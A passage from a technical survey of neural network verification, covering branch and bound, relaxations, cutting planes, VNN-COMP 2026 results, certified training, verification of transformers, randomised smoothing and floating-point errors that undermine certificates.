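A graphics processor is underused near the root, since a tree needs eight full levels to reach 256 cases. FSB and lookahead make good use of the spare capacity. Simulating one split for each of 15 candidates produces 30 cases, which the processor can bound in a single batch, and the better first splits benefit the whole tree.

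### Activation functions without straight pieces

One split at zero makes a ReLU linear on each side, while splitting a sigmoid's input range anywhere leaves pieces that are still curved but flatter and easier to enclose between lines. Between 0 and 2, the line that joins the ends of the sigmoid's graph runs up to 0.041 below the curve. After a split at 1, the largest gaps are 0.007 on the left and 0.012 on the right. A split at 1.1 makes both about 0.009, so the midpoint isn't always the best place to split.

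Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed GenBaB for such functions in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. For these functions, a verifier has to choose both a neuron and where to cut its range. GenBaB works out good cutting points in advance and looks them up during the search. Shmuel and Katz (2026) also report in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that case splitting works for general activation functions. Their own method uses branching scores to pick neurons for a joint relaxation.

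The termination proof does not carry over to sigmoid networks, because no finite number of splits makes a sigmoid linear. The guarantee is similar to that of input splitting. The search ends whenever the smallest margin is not exactly zero, provided that the bounds take account of the split constraints and the search keeps narrowing every neuron's range.

Branch and bound can also divide quantities outside the network. For a network that controls a physical system, Akinwande and colleagues build one graph from the controller and the equations of motion over several time steps. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can split a neuron in the controller or the range of a state variable, such as a position, at any step. One search therefore reduces the errors from both the network and the physics.

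## Tighter relaxations or more splitting

When a verifier cannot settle a case, it can split the case or spend more time computing a tighter bound. Each extra level of splits can double the number of cases, so a bound that takes twice as long breaks even if it makes the tree one level shallower. A bound that takes 200 times as long has to remove nearly eight levels to break even. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, solving a linear program took roughly 200 times as long as optimised bound propagation, but on their easy properties it reduced the number of cases only by a factor of 4.4.

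Results like this favour bounds that are quick to compute, combined with many splits. The opposing argument is that some errors in these bounds disappear only after a very large number of splits, while one well-chosen constraint removes them immediately.

### What separate triangles miss

On the small network, separate triangles give no better bound than m ≥ −0.5, because at the input (1, 0) they allow both neurons to output 1.5 instead of 1.

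Considering the two neurons together removes the error. The quantity g = a1 + a2 − x1 is the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it is at most 1 on the square, and therefore

a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + x1.

Adding the upper lines of the two triangles gives only a1 + a2 ≤ 2 + x1. With the joint constraint, m ≥ 1.5 − x1 ≥ 0.5, and 0.5 is the true minimum.

A joint constraint improves on the two triangles here because the pre-activations z1 and z2 share their inputs, so |z1| + |z2| never exceeds 2. If z1 and z2 could vary independently between −2 and 2, both neurons could output 2 at once, and no joint constraint would give a tighter relaxation.

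The single-neuron constraints of Anderson and colleagues also reach 0.5, because they involve a neuron's inputs instead of only z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* uses constraints of this kind in a fast propagation algorithm, which verified more than the best possible triangle-based method did.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to every method that replaces each activation function with a convex set over the range of its pre-activation, whether the method solves the relaxed problem directly or through a dual. These methods include Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and the duals of Wong and Kolter and of Dvijotham and colleagues. For ReLU networks, the limit is the bound from the triangle linear program when linear programs also compute the range of every hidden neuron.

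The theorem does not give the distance between this limit and the exact value, so Salman and colleagues computed it. They estimated that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 10,000 linear programs per image. At 10 seconds each, these would take more than a day on one processor.

The table gives bounds on the percentage of test digits that the network misclassifies or that a perturbation can make it misclassify. PGD gives a lower bound, since it finds actual errors. The two relaxations give upper bounds. The MILP solver, with a one-hour limit, gives both.

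| Training and radius | PGD | MILP solver | Best triangle bound | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Ordinary, 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| PGD attacks, 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36 to 30.81 | 60.14 | 67.50 |
| Provable bound, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

The network trained on PGD attacks has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and the others have two layers of 100. For the ordinarily trained network at radius 0.02, the MILP solver proved robustness on at least 12.9 per cent of the images for which the best triangle bound failed. Those images are robust, so the bound failed on them because of the relaxation. The solver also starts from a relaxation of each ReLU, so the comparison is good evidence for splitting. But at radius 0.05 the solver left about 40 per cent of the images undecided, so splitting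 was not enough there either.

A second experiment measured the largest radius that each method could certify, on ten images per network. For digit networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the triangle bound certified. Part of this gap may exist because PGD can miss closer counterexamples.

The barrier matters less for networks trained to have tight bounds. In the last row of the table, the true figure is 14.45 per cent, and even the fastest method gives 18.32 per cent. Salman and colleagues add that a loose bound can still be a good training objective, as earlier training with interval bounds had shown.

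### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan and colleagues (2018) avoided the barrier by describing the ReLU with a quadratic equation. The output a equals ReLU(z) exactly when

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0.

The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and arranges the new variables in a matrix. It requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, so any square, such as (a1 − 3·x2)², must still be nonnegative when it is expanded and written with the new variables. Minimising the margin under these conditions is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle.

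The small network shows how this can help. The quadratic equation is equivalent to (a − z/2)² = z²/4. Adding the equations for both neurons gives

(a1 − z1/2)² + (a2 − z2/2)² = (z1² + z2²)/4 = (x1² + x2²)/2 ≤ 1.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 have a sum of at most √2. Since z1/2 + z2/2 = x1, this means a1 + a2 − x1 ≤ √2.

| Relaxation | a1 + a2 − x1 at most | m at least |
|---|---|---|
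| Separate triangles | 2 | −0.5 |
| Semidefinite | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0.086 |
| Both neurons jointly | 1 | 0.5 |

The semidefinite relaxation therefore proves the property without a split. However, Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron. For example, if z = x + 0.5 with x between −1 and 1, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.375 at z = 0, while the semidefinite relaxation allows up to 0.433.

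The larger problem is the size of the matrix, which has a row and a column for every input and neuron. A digit network with 1,000 neurons needs a matrix with about three million entries. A linear program for the same network needs only a few constraints per neuron, apart from the weighted sums.

### Joint constraints on groups of neurons

kPoly (2019) and its successor PRIMA (2022) add joint constraints on small groups of neurons throughout the network, and PRIMA approximates the convex hull of each group to save time. MN-BaB (2022) uses such constraints inside branch and bound. The number of possible groups grows quickly: a layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

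Shmuel and Katz therefore select only two or three neurons at a time, all from one layer. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from a branching rule, reasoning that neurons worth splitting also have the most harmful relaxations. For each group, their method fixes the coefficients of several constraints in advance and computes only the constants. Two neurons give four combinations of signs, three give 20, and four would give 72.

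One of these constraints for the small network has the form

(a1 − z1/2) + (a2 − z2/2) ≤ t.

The triangles give t = 2. To improve on this, the method computes t separately for each activation pattern. The left-hand side is x1 if both neurons are active, x2 if only the first is, −x2 if only the second is, and −x1 if neither is. Each of these has a maximum of 1 on the square, and the method keeps the largest of the four maxima, so t = 1. Checking all four patterns adds only one constraint and creates no new cases. The method then uses the constraints in linear programs to tighten the bounds of individual neurons, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

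Shmuel and Katz added this step to Marabou, where it runs before the search begins. After the first split, Marabou still uses DeepPoly's bounds, which are faster to compute. They compared it with DeepPoly alone and with a version that forms groups from nearly all unstable neurons. The networks classify digits and have between 280 and 800 hidden neurons. Most use the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of returning zero. Each query had a limit of 14,100 seconds, and the times are averages over the queries that each version solved.

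| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Selected groups | Nearly all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 in 129 s | 100 in 67 s | 40 in 5,003 s |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 in 501 s | 98 in 294 s | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 in 16 s | 29 in 1,321 s | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 in 6,742 s | 18 in 6,138 s | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 in 46 s | 29 in 54 s | 36 in 6,485 s |
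| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 in 19 s | 27 in 22 s | 18 in 50 s |

Overall, using selected groups solved 301 of the 344 queries, compared with 202 for DeepPoly alone and 94 for nearly all groups. This supports computing tighter bounds at the root, but one network accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries solved with selected groups rather than DeepPoly alone. Another 144 queries, from four of the networks, all concern the same image. DeepPoly alone was faster on several dozen easy queries that did not need tighter bounds.

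The network with products and softmax is an exception. Forming nearly all groups solved every query on it, including seven that forming only selected groups left unsolved, but took almost two hours on average.

### Cutting planes

Cutting planes, which Anderson and colleagues used to speed up a MILP solver, also work in bound propagation. GCP-CROWN (2022) gives each cut a nonnegative multiplier, as β-CROWN does for split constraints, and optimizes that multiplier by gradient steps.

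Take the cut a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + x1 with a multiplier γ between 0 and 1. The cut then replaces a share γ of the two upper lines, which gives

m ≥ 2.5 − γ(1 + x1) − (1 − γ)(2 + x1) = 0.5 + γ − x1.

The bound on the square is −0.5 + γ, so it rises from −0.5 without the cut to 0.5 when γ = 1. No linear-programming solver is needed once the cut is known.

Finding good cuts is harder. Shmuel and Katz describe GCP-CROWN as obtaining them from a MILP solver and BICCOS (2024) as inferring them from branching that the verifier has already done. Suppose the search has ruled out a counterexample with both neurons active. In terms of the binary variables of the MILP encoding, any remaining counterexample satisfies

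d1 + d2 ≤ 1.

The encoding also contains a1 ≤ 2·d1 and a2 ≤ 2·d2, so a1 + a2 ≤ 2 and m ≥ 0.5. After refuting one of the four patterns, the verifier can settle the other three with a single relaxation. The learned clauses of Elsaleh and colleagues record the same fact, but a clause has no effect until the search fixes one of the neurons, whereas the inequality improves the bound before either is fixed.

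A cut becomes weaker as it involves more neurons. If a refuted case had 20 active neurons, the corresponding cut requires their binary variables to add up to at most 19. A relaxed solution can satisfy this by setting each variable to 0.95, so it helps to identify which splits were responsible for the refutation and include only those in the cut.

### Clipping the input region

*Clip-and-Verify* tightens bounds by discarding inputs that cannot be counterexamples. On the small network, linear bound propagation gives m ≥ 0.5 − x1. A counterexample needs m ≤ 0, so it must have x1 ≥ 0.5, and the verifier can shrink the square to the strip with x1 between 0.5 and 1. On that strip, the lower bound on m is 0.1, as in the earlier tree that split on x1, so the property holds. This takes two passes and no splits, while the tree needed five cases.

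Clipping a box works less well with many inputs. If the lower bound is −0.5 and each pixel can change it by at most 0.01, no single pixel's range can be shortened, because the bound stays negative whatever value that pixel takes. *Clip-and-Verify* therefore also uses the linear constraints directly to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons. The constraints are mostly by-products of bound propagation, and the calculation runs on a graphics processor without an external solver. The method reduces the number of cases the search has to examine, and it is part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025.

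### Limits of joint relaxations

Baader and colleagues proved that triangles cannot be exact for the maximum of two inputs on every box, but a constraint that refers to the neuron's inputs can give tighter bounds. In the earlier example, x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs between 0 and 1, the neuron's output is at most 1 − x2 because x1 is at most 1. Adding this constraint lowers the upper bound on the sum from 1.5 to the exact value of 1.

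Constraints on whole layers have limits too. On the segment where x1 = 0 and x2 lies between −1 and 1, the small network has z1 = x2 and z2 = −x2, so at most one neuron has a positive output. Suppose a second layer computes a3 = ReLU(a1 − a2), and the margin is 0.25 − (a1 − a3). Then a1 − a3 is the smaller of a1 and a2, which is always 0, so the margin is 0.25 everywhere.

Suppose a verifier uses the exact convex hull of the first layer's outputs. The hull contains the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it also contains their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which the network never produces. At the midpoint, a3 = 0 and the margin is −0.25. No linear constraint on the first layer alone can exclude this point, because any such constraint that holds at both outputs also holds at their midpoint. A single split on z1 solves the problem, because both neurons are stable in each half.

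A constraint covering both layers would also remove the error. In general, the convex hull of the whole network gives the exact minimum of any linear margin. But as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* observes, finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem. Practical relaxations therefore leave some error, and a complete verifier needs splitting to remove it.

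### When each approach pays

Bounds that are quick to compute are the better choice when the first pass nearly settles the property, as it often does for networks trained with provable bounds. They also run well on graphics processors. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, using them meant checking more cases, but the time saved on each case more than made up for the extra cases.

Bunel and colleagues found the opposite on the aircraft networks, where refreshing every neuron's range after each split helped overall even though it made each case much slower. The two findings are compatible because the slower bounds in Bunel and colleagues' work removed errors that were spreading through every later layer, whereas the linear programs in Xu and colleagues' comparison improved little on a fast, well-optimised bound.

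Tighter constraints are most promising when many neurons depend on the same inputs and the first bound is far below zero, because splitting would have to fix those neurons one by one. They are also more useful near the root, where they can help with every later case. Davis and colleagues use their slow branching rule only at the top of the tree for the same reason. If the property is false, a tighter bound may close some cases but cannot determine whether the property holds, so it is usually better to try an attack first.

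Current competition results cannot be used to settle the remaining cases, because the competition compares whole tools. Ladner and colleagues explain that teams at VNN-COMP 2026 chose between machines of equal cost, with or without a graphics processor, and that the time limits in each benchmark could add up to at most six hours. But the winner combines quickly computed bounds, splitting and the cuts of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, so its score does not measure what any one of them contributes.

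A more informative experiment would use one verifier with the same attack and splitting rule, and change only the bounding method. It would run every version on hardware of equal cost and report the number of cases, the time per case and the properties solved at several time limits, because the limit could change the outcome. VNN-COMP allows an average of 3.6 minutes per instance on a benchmark of 100 instances, while Shmuel and Katz allowed almost four hours. On two of their six networks, the queries solved with selected groups took more than 20 minutes on average.

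## How large a network complete methods can handle

The number of neurons or weights in a network is a poor guide to whether a complete verifier will finish. In 2017, Reluplex needed hours for some queries on networks with 300 ReLUs. Complete verifiers now resolve about 95 per cent of the queries on some image classifiers with over 200,000 ReLUs, but the winner of VNN-COMP 2026 left more than a third of the queries unresolved on two transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each.

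### What the 2026 competition measured

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. An instance is a network, a property and a time limit. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Ten ran on a cloud machine with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor, and three ran on an equally priced one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues explain that tools earn no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The scoring rules described earlier apply to each instance, and the organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

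| Tool | Place | Counterexamples | Proofs | Settled | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN settled every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, propagates zonotopes and uses branch and bound on the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones.

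Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It scored 2,278.6 points against the winner's 2,344.0. Published methods are evidently now good enough for a small team with an AI assistant to build a leading verifier from them. But Vibecheck did not raise the limit on difficult networks, and it had trouble with mostly the same benchmarks as α,β-CROWN.

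### How much splitting adds

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It first runs a PGD attack. If the attack fails, it tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and if neither bound proves the property, it returns "unknown". It never splits the problem into cases, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what a complete search adds.

The totals in the table exaggerate the difference, because SuperSimple settled instances in only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. Those 16 contain 2,815 instances. On them SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,087, and 544 proofs to its 1,607. (Choosing the benchmarks this way slightly favours SuperSimple, since it may have tried others and settled nothing.)

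A plain attack, then, finds nearly all the counterexamples. Of the 80 extra ones that α,β-CROWN found, 61 come from two artificial benchmarks built to test verifiers, one with hidden counterexamples and one that encodes 3-SAT formulas. However, SuperSimple produced only a third as many proofs as α,β-CROWN.

Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple. On two of the 16 benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers had removed the instances that plain CROWN can prove, and SuperSimple proved nothing there. Without those two, it found 41 per cent as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. It also ran without a graphics processor or cutting planes, so splitting accounts for only part of the remaining gap.

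The gap between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN varies greatly by benchmark. On malware classifiers, they proved 120 and 121 properties respectively. On the ACAS Xu networks, they proved 54 and 139. On a set of classifiers trained for provable robustness, they proved 0 and 27.

### Why 94 per cent does not carry over to other networks

The competition's instances are not a random sample of the networks that people use. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Members of the competing teams proposed 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven. Several of these proposals are deliberately hard. Tool authors also choose their own settings.

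The safeNLP benchmark supplies almost a third of the instances. A language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs assigns the sentence to one of two classes. The proof covers only the classifier. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, which raises their overall shares of settled instances.

The input sets can also be very small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a classifier has to recognise an object while the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties. But no tool proved any property of the three traffic-sign networks, in which most weights are restricted to 1 and −1. The best tool found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances.

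Outside the competition, researchers often choose a network because they expect to be able to verify it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses a four-layer residual network, partly because its small size makes it easier to verify. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), branch and bound with a 45-second limit left 1 per cent of queries undecided for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and 5 per cent for an aircraft-taxiing network. These results are useful for the chosen models, but the low timeout rates are partly due to the choice of network.

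### Why parameter counts mislead

The number of parameters mainly affects how much computation each bound takes. The number of cases depends on how many neurons are unstable, how their errors combine, and how far the first bound lies below zero. The table compares parameter counts with α,β-CROWN's results. The input dimension is the number of input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimension | Settled |
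|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network caused no timeouts, while the transformers, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, left the most queries open. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow the whole image to change. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so splitting the input region works well however many weights the network has. The transformers take a whole photograph as input and multiply together quantities that depend on it.

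One can even make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is stable and outputs z. We can replace it with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which also equals z but contains two unstable ReLUs. The ReluSplitter benchmark applies the same principle, turning stable neurons into unstable ones while preserving the network's function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 of its instances, but PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

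The size of the perturbation also matters. *FocusBranch* (2026) studies ℓ0 robustness, where an attacker may change a limited number of pixels by any amount. A 28 by 28 picture has about 80 million sets of three pixels and 316 trillion sets of six. FocusBranch verified 99.8 per cent of its candidate instances for three pixels and 98.8 per cent for four, but only 87.8 per cent across all limits from three to six. The decline would probably have been steeper if the two most difficult networks had also been tested with more than three pixels.

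### Training networks for verification

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including a bound in the training loss, as in the interval training described earlier. Interval bounds are loose, so training on them alone tends to restrict the network more than robustness requires and reduce its accuracy.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced in 2024, mixes the interval loss with the loss on an input found by an attack. The small network shows how. Take the loss max(0, 1 − margin). An attack finds the true minimum margin of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.5, while the interval bound of −1.5 gives a loss of 2.5. If the interval loss has a weight of 0.1, the combined loss is

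0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.7.

A larger weight usually makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. An older approach, in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), instead encourages each ReLU to stay either active or inactive over the whole box, so an exact verifier has fewer cases to consider.

Researchers compare such networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For each correctly classified image, it runs an attack, then interval bounds, CROWN, α-CROWN, and branch and bound, stopping as soon as one of them shows whether the network is robust on that image. Each image gets at most 1,000 seconds, of which branch and bound can use 400.

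The usual architecture is CNN-7. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) describes it as five convolutional layers with 64 or 128 filters each, a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, and an output layer. For CIFAR-10 images, it has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million weights. Certifying one network on the whole CIFAR-10 test set took about 11 hours on a desktop with one GPU, or roughly four seconds per image.

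Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, three of the usual width and three wider ones. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues include the results:

| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
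| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5 per cent) timed out. Those queries used almost 35 days of machine time and produced no verdict.

Because of the timeouts, it is also unclear which of the first two networks is more robust. The share of images that are both correctly classified and robust is between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent for the ordinary CNN-7 and between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent for the wide one, depending on how many of the undecided images are robust. The wide network could therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

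The larger radius on CIFAR-10 led to fewer timeouts, even though a larger box makes more neurons unstable in a fixed network. Kaulen trained a separate network for each radius, and training for 8/255 probably constrained the neurons much more. It also lowered standard accuracy to about 57 per cent, on a data set where ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent.

Certified training therefore makes exact verification possible at this size, but not routine. For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 queries of varying difficulty from these six networks, including 18 that had timed out. Given about six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16.

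### Transformers and language models

The exact encodings used for ReLU networks do not extend to transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) points out that two standard transformer operations require exponentials or divisions, which linear arithmetic cannot express. These are softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. The paper therefore uses CROWN, an incomplete method, for these models. It also runs an attack for each claim, so the true robust radius lies between the radius that CROWN certifies and the radius at which the attack succeeds.

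Branch and bound can tighten such bounds, as GenBaB does. VNN-COMP tests this on two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60 per cent accuracy. One has two layers and the other has three, each with three attention heads. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training. The perturbation radius is 1/255, and the team removed instances that an attack could refute or a CROWN-like method could prove.

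On the remaining 200 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 123 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 as proved. No tool found a counterexample, so the competition could not check the extra 77 claims. ACT trailed far behind the leaders elsewhere, so these claims need independent confirmation before they count as progress on transformers.

Work on language models has handled larger networks, but with weaker methods. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for BERT-tiny, a text classifier with two layers and 4.4 million parameters, and for GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. For GPT-2, it examines whether the predicted next token, out of a vocabulary of 50,257, stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. A proof would therefore not cover replacing one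 word with another.

These results are not proofs in the sense used so far, because the method widens its error estimates by a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, some certificates were false. With a multiplier of 2, there were no false certificates in 450 tests, but the share certified at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54 to 40 per cent. The tests are encouraging, but they do not rule out false certificates on other inputs.

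Other groups use zonotopes that do enclose every output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the zonotope tool CORA to language models, and *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen of the NeuralSAT group, proposes an abstract domain for large GPT models. Such an enclosure can prove a property of a large model, but if the proof fails, the property may or may not hold. None of this work gives a complete verifier for a full-size language model.

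### Randomised smoothing

If a network is too large for any of these methods, one can change the classifier and accept a statistical guarantee. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most frequent label. It only needs to run the network, so it works with any architecture. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, compares such probabilistic methods with deterministic verifiers.

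Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the most frequent label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier keeps this label for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

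The exact value of p is unknown, so one estimates a lower bound from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence. With σ = 0.25, this bound gives R ≈ 0.62. For a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius almost 3/255.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, which may still change its answer inside the ball. Unlike a proof, it can also be wrong because it relies on sampling, here with a probability of at most one in a thousand for each certificate. Every prediction also requires many runs of the network, and the noise usually reduces accuracy. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a large image classifier, but they are hard to justify for the aircraft networks, where an exact proof about the deployed network is feasible.

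### Will exact proofs reach larger networks?

Complete verification will probably stay confined to small or specially trained networks. The problem is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* says leading verifiers usually give up completeness on large networks because of this hardness. The networks in certified-robustness research have also grown slowly. The largest network in *SoK*'s experiments had about 200,000 neurons, and the CNN-7 that researchers still use has about 230,000.

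Max Tegmark goes further in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. He argues that people should have AI systems write verified code instead of assuming that they will deploy powerful neural networks directly. His group reports success rates of 82 per cent in the programming language Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean. This approach avoids verifying the network, but it works only for tasks that an ordinary program can do, which excludes tasks such as recognising a cat in a photograph.

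The optimists point to practical obstacles, such as memory, that engineering can remove. Bounding a layer of 65,536 neurons in terms of another layer of the same size can require about 4.3 billion coefficients, or 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and CNN-7 has layers of this size. Storing separate coefficients for upper and lower bounds would alone exceed the memory of the competition's graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to spread the coefficients over several processors.

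More hardware lets larger networks fit in memory and speeds up each bound, but a thousandfold increase in computing power allows only about ten more levels of full splitting, because the tree doubles with every level. Training can help more because it reduces the number of cases, and the CNN-7 results would not have been possible without it.

So the optimistic case depends mainly on whether certified training can be made to reduce accuracy less, and progress on this has been slow. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen's CNN-7 exceeds the best network of 2019, described earlier, by 7.7 percentage points in standard accuracy but by only about 3.5 points in certified accuracy.

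## Whether a "verified" verdict can be trusted

A verifier can report that a property holds while the running system violates it. The proof may apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. The verifier may also round in its own calculations, or its code may contain a bug. These faults need separate remedies, since even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about software that rounds.

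### When the network rounds

Most networks run in floating point, a number format with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, so it cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216.

The exact sum of 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216 is 1, but a neuron that adds them in that order in single precision outputs 0. It outputs 1 if it adds the two large numbers first. A verifier that reasons about real numbers correctly proves that the output is above 0.5, yet on some machines the neuron outputs 0. Software libraries choose the order of additions for speed, so the order can differ between processors and between versions of the same library.

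An attacker who supplies the network can use this neuron as a switch by adding 100(1 − d) to the score of a wrong label, where d is the neuron's output. In exact arithmetic d = 1, so the added term is zero. The network is then as robust as before, and a complete verifier for real numbers will eventually certify it. On a machine where d = 0, the wrong label's score rises by 100. A buyer who verifies the network and then tests it on a machine where d = 1 will not notice the switch.

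Networks with ordinary trained weights are vulnerable too, as Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed. They trained small convolutional classifiers for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and picked 32 images from each data set that MIPVerify had certified. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken the image until the certificate is about to fail. MIPVerify still certifies the image at the chosen brightness, but not at one less than a ten-millionth lower.
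2. Use MIPVerify to find the input in the box with the smallest margin, which is now barely above zero.
3. Change the pixels of that input at random by up to 0.0000002, keeping any change that lowers the margin the software actually computes.

Changes this small affect the output mainly through accumulated rounding errors. Jia and Rinard attacked five implementations of convolution in PyTorch. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 32.

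| Implementation | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In 82 of the 320 cases, the attack produced an input that MIPVerify had ruled out. The Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them. Many of the other attacks failed because MIPVerify timed out before it found an input close enough to the boundary. The attack deliberately moves each image to the edge of what the verifier can certify, so these numbers do not estimate how often certificates fail in normal use.

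CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds lie below the true minimum, so any image it certifies has some margin to spare, which absorbs small rounding errors.

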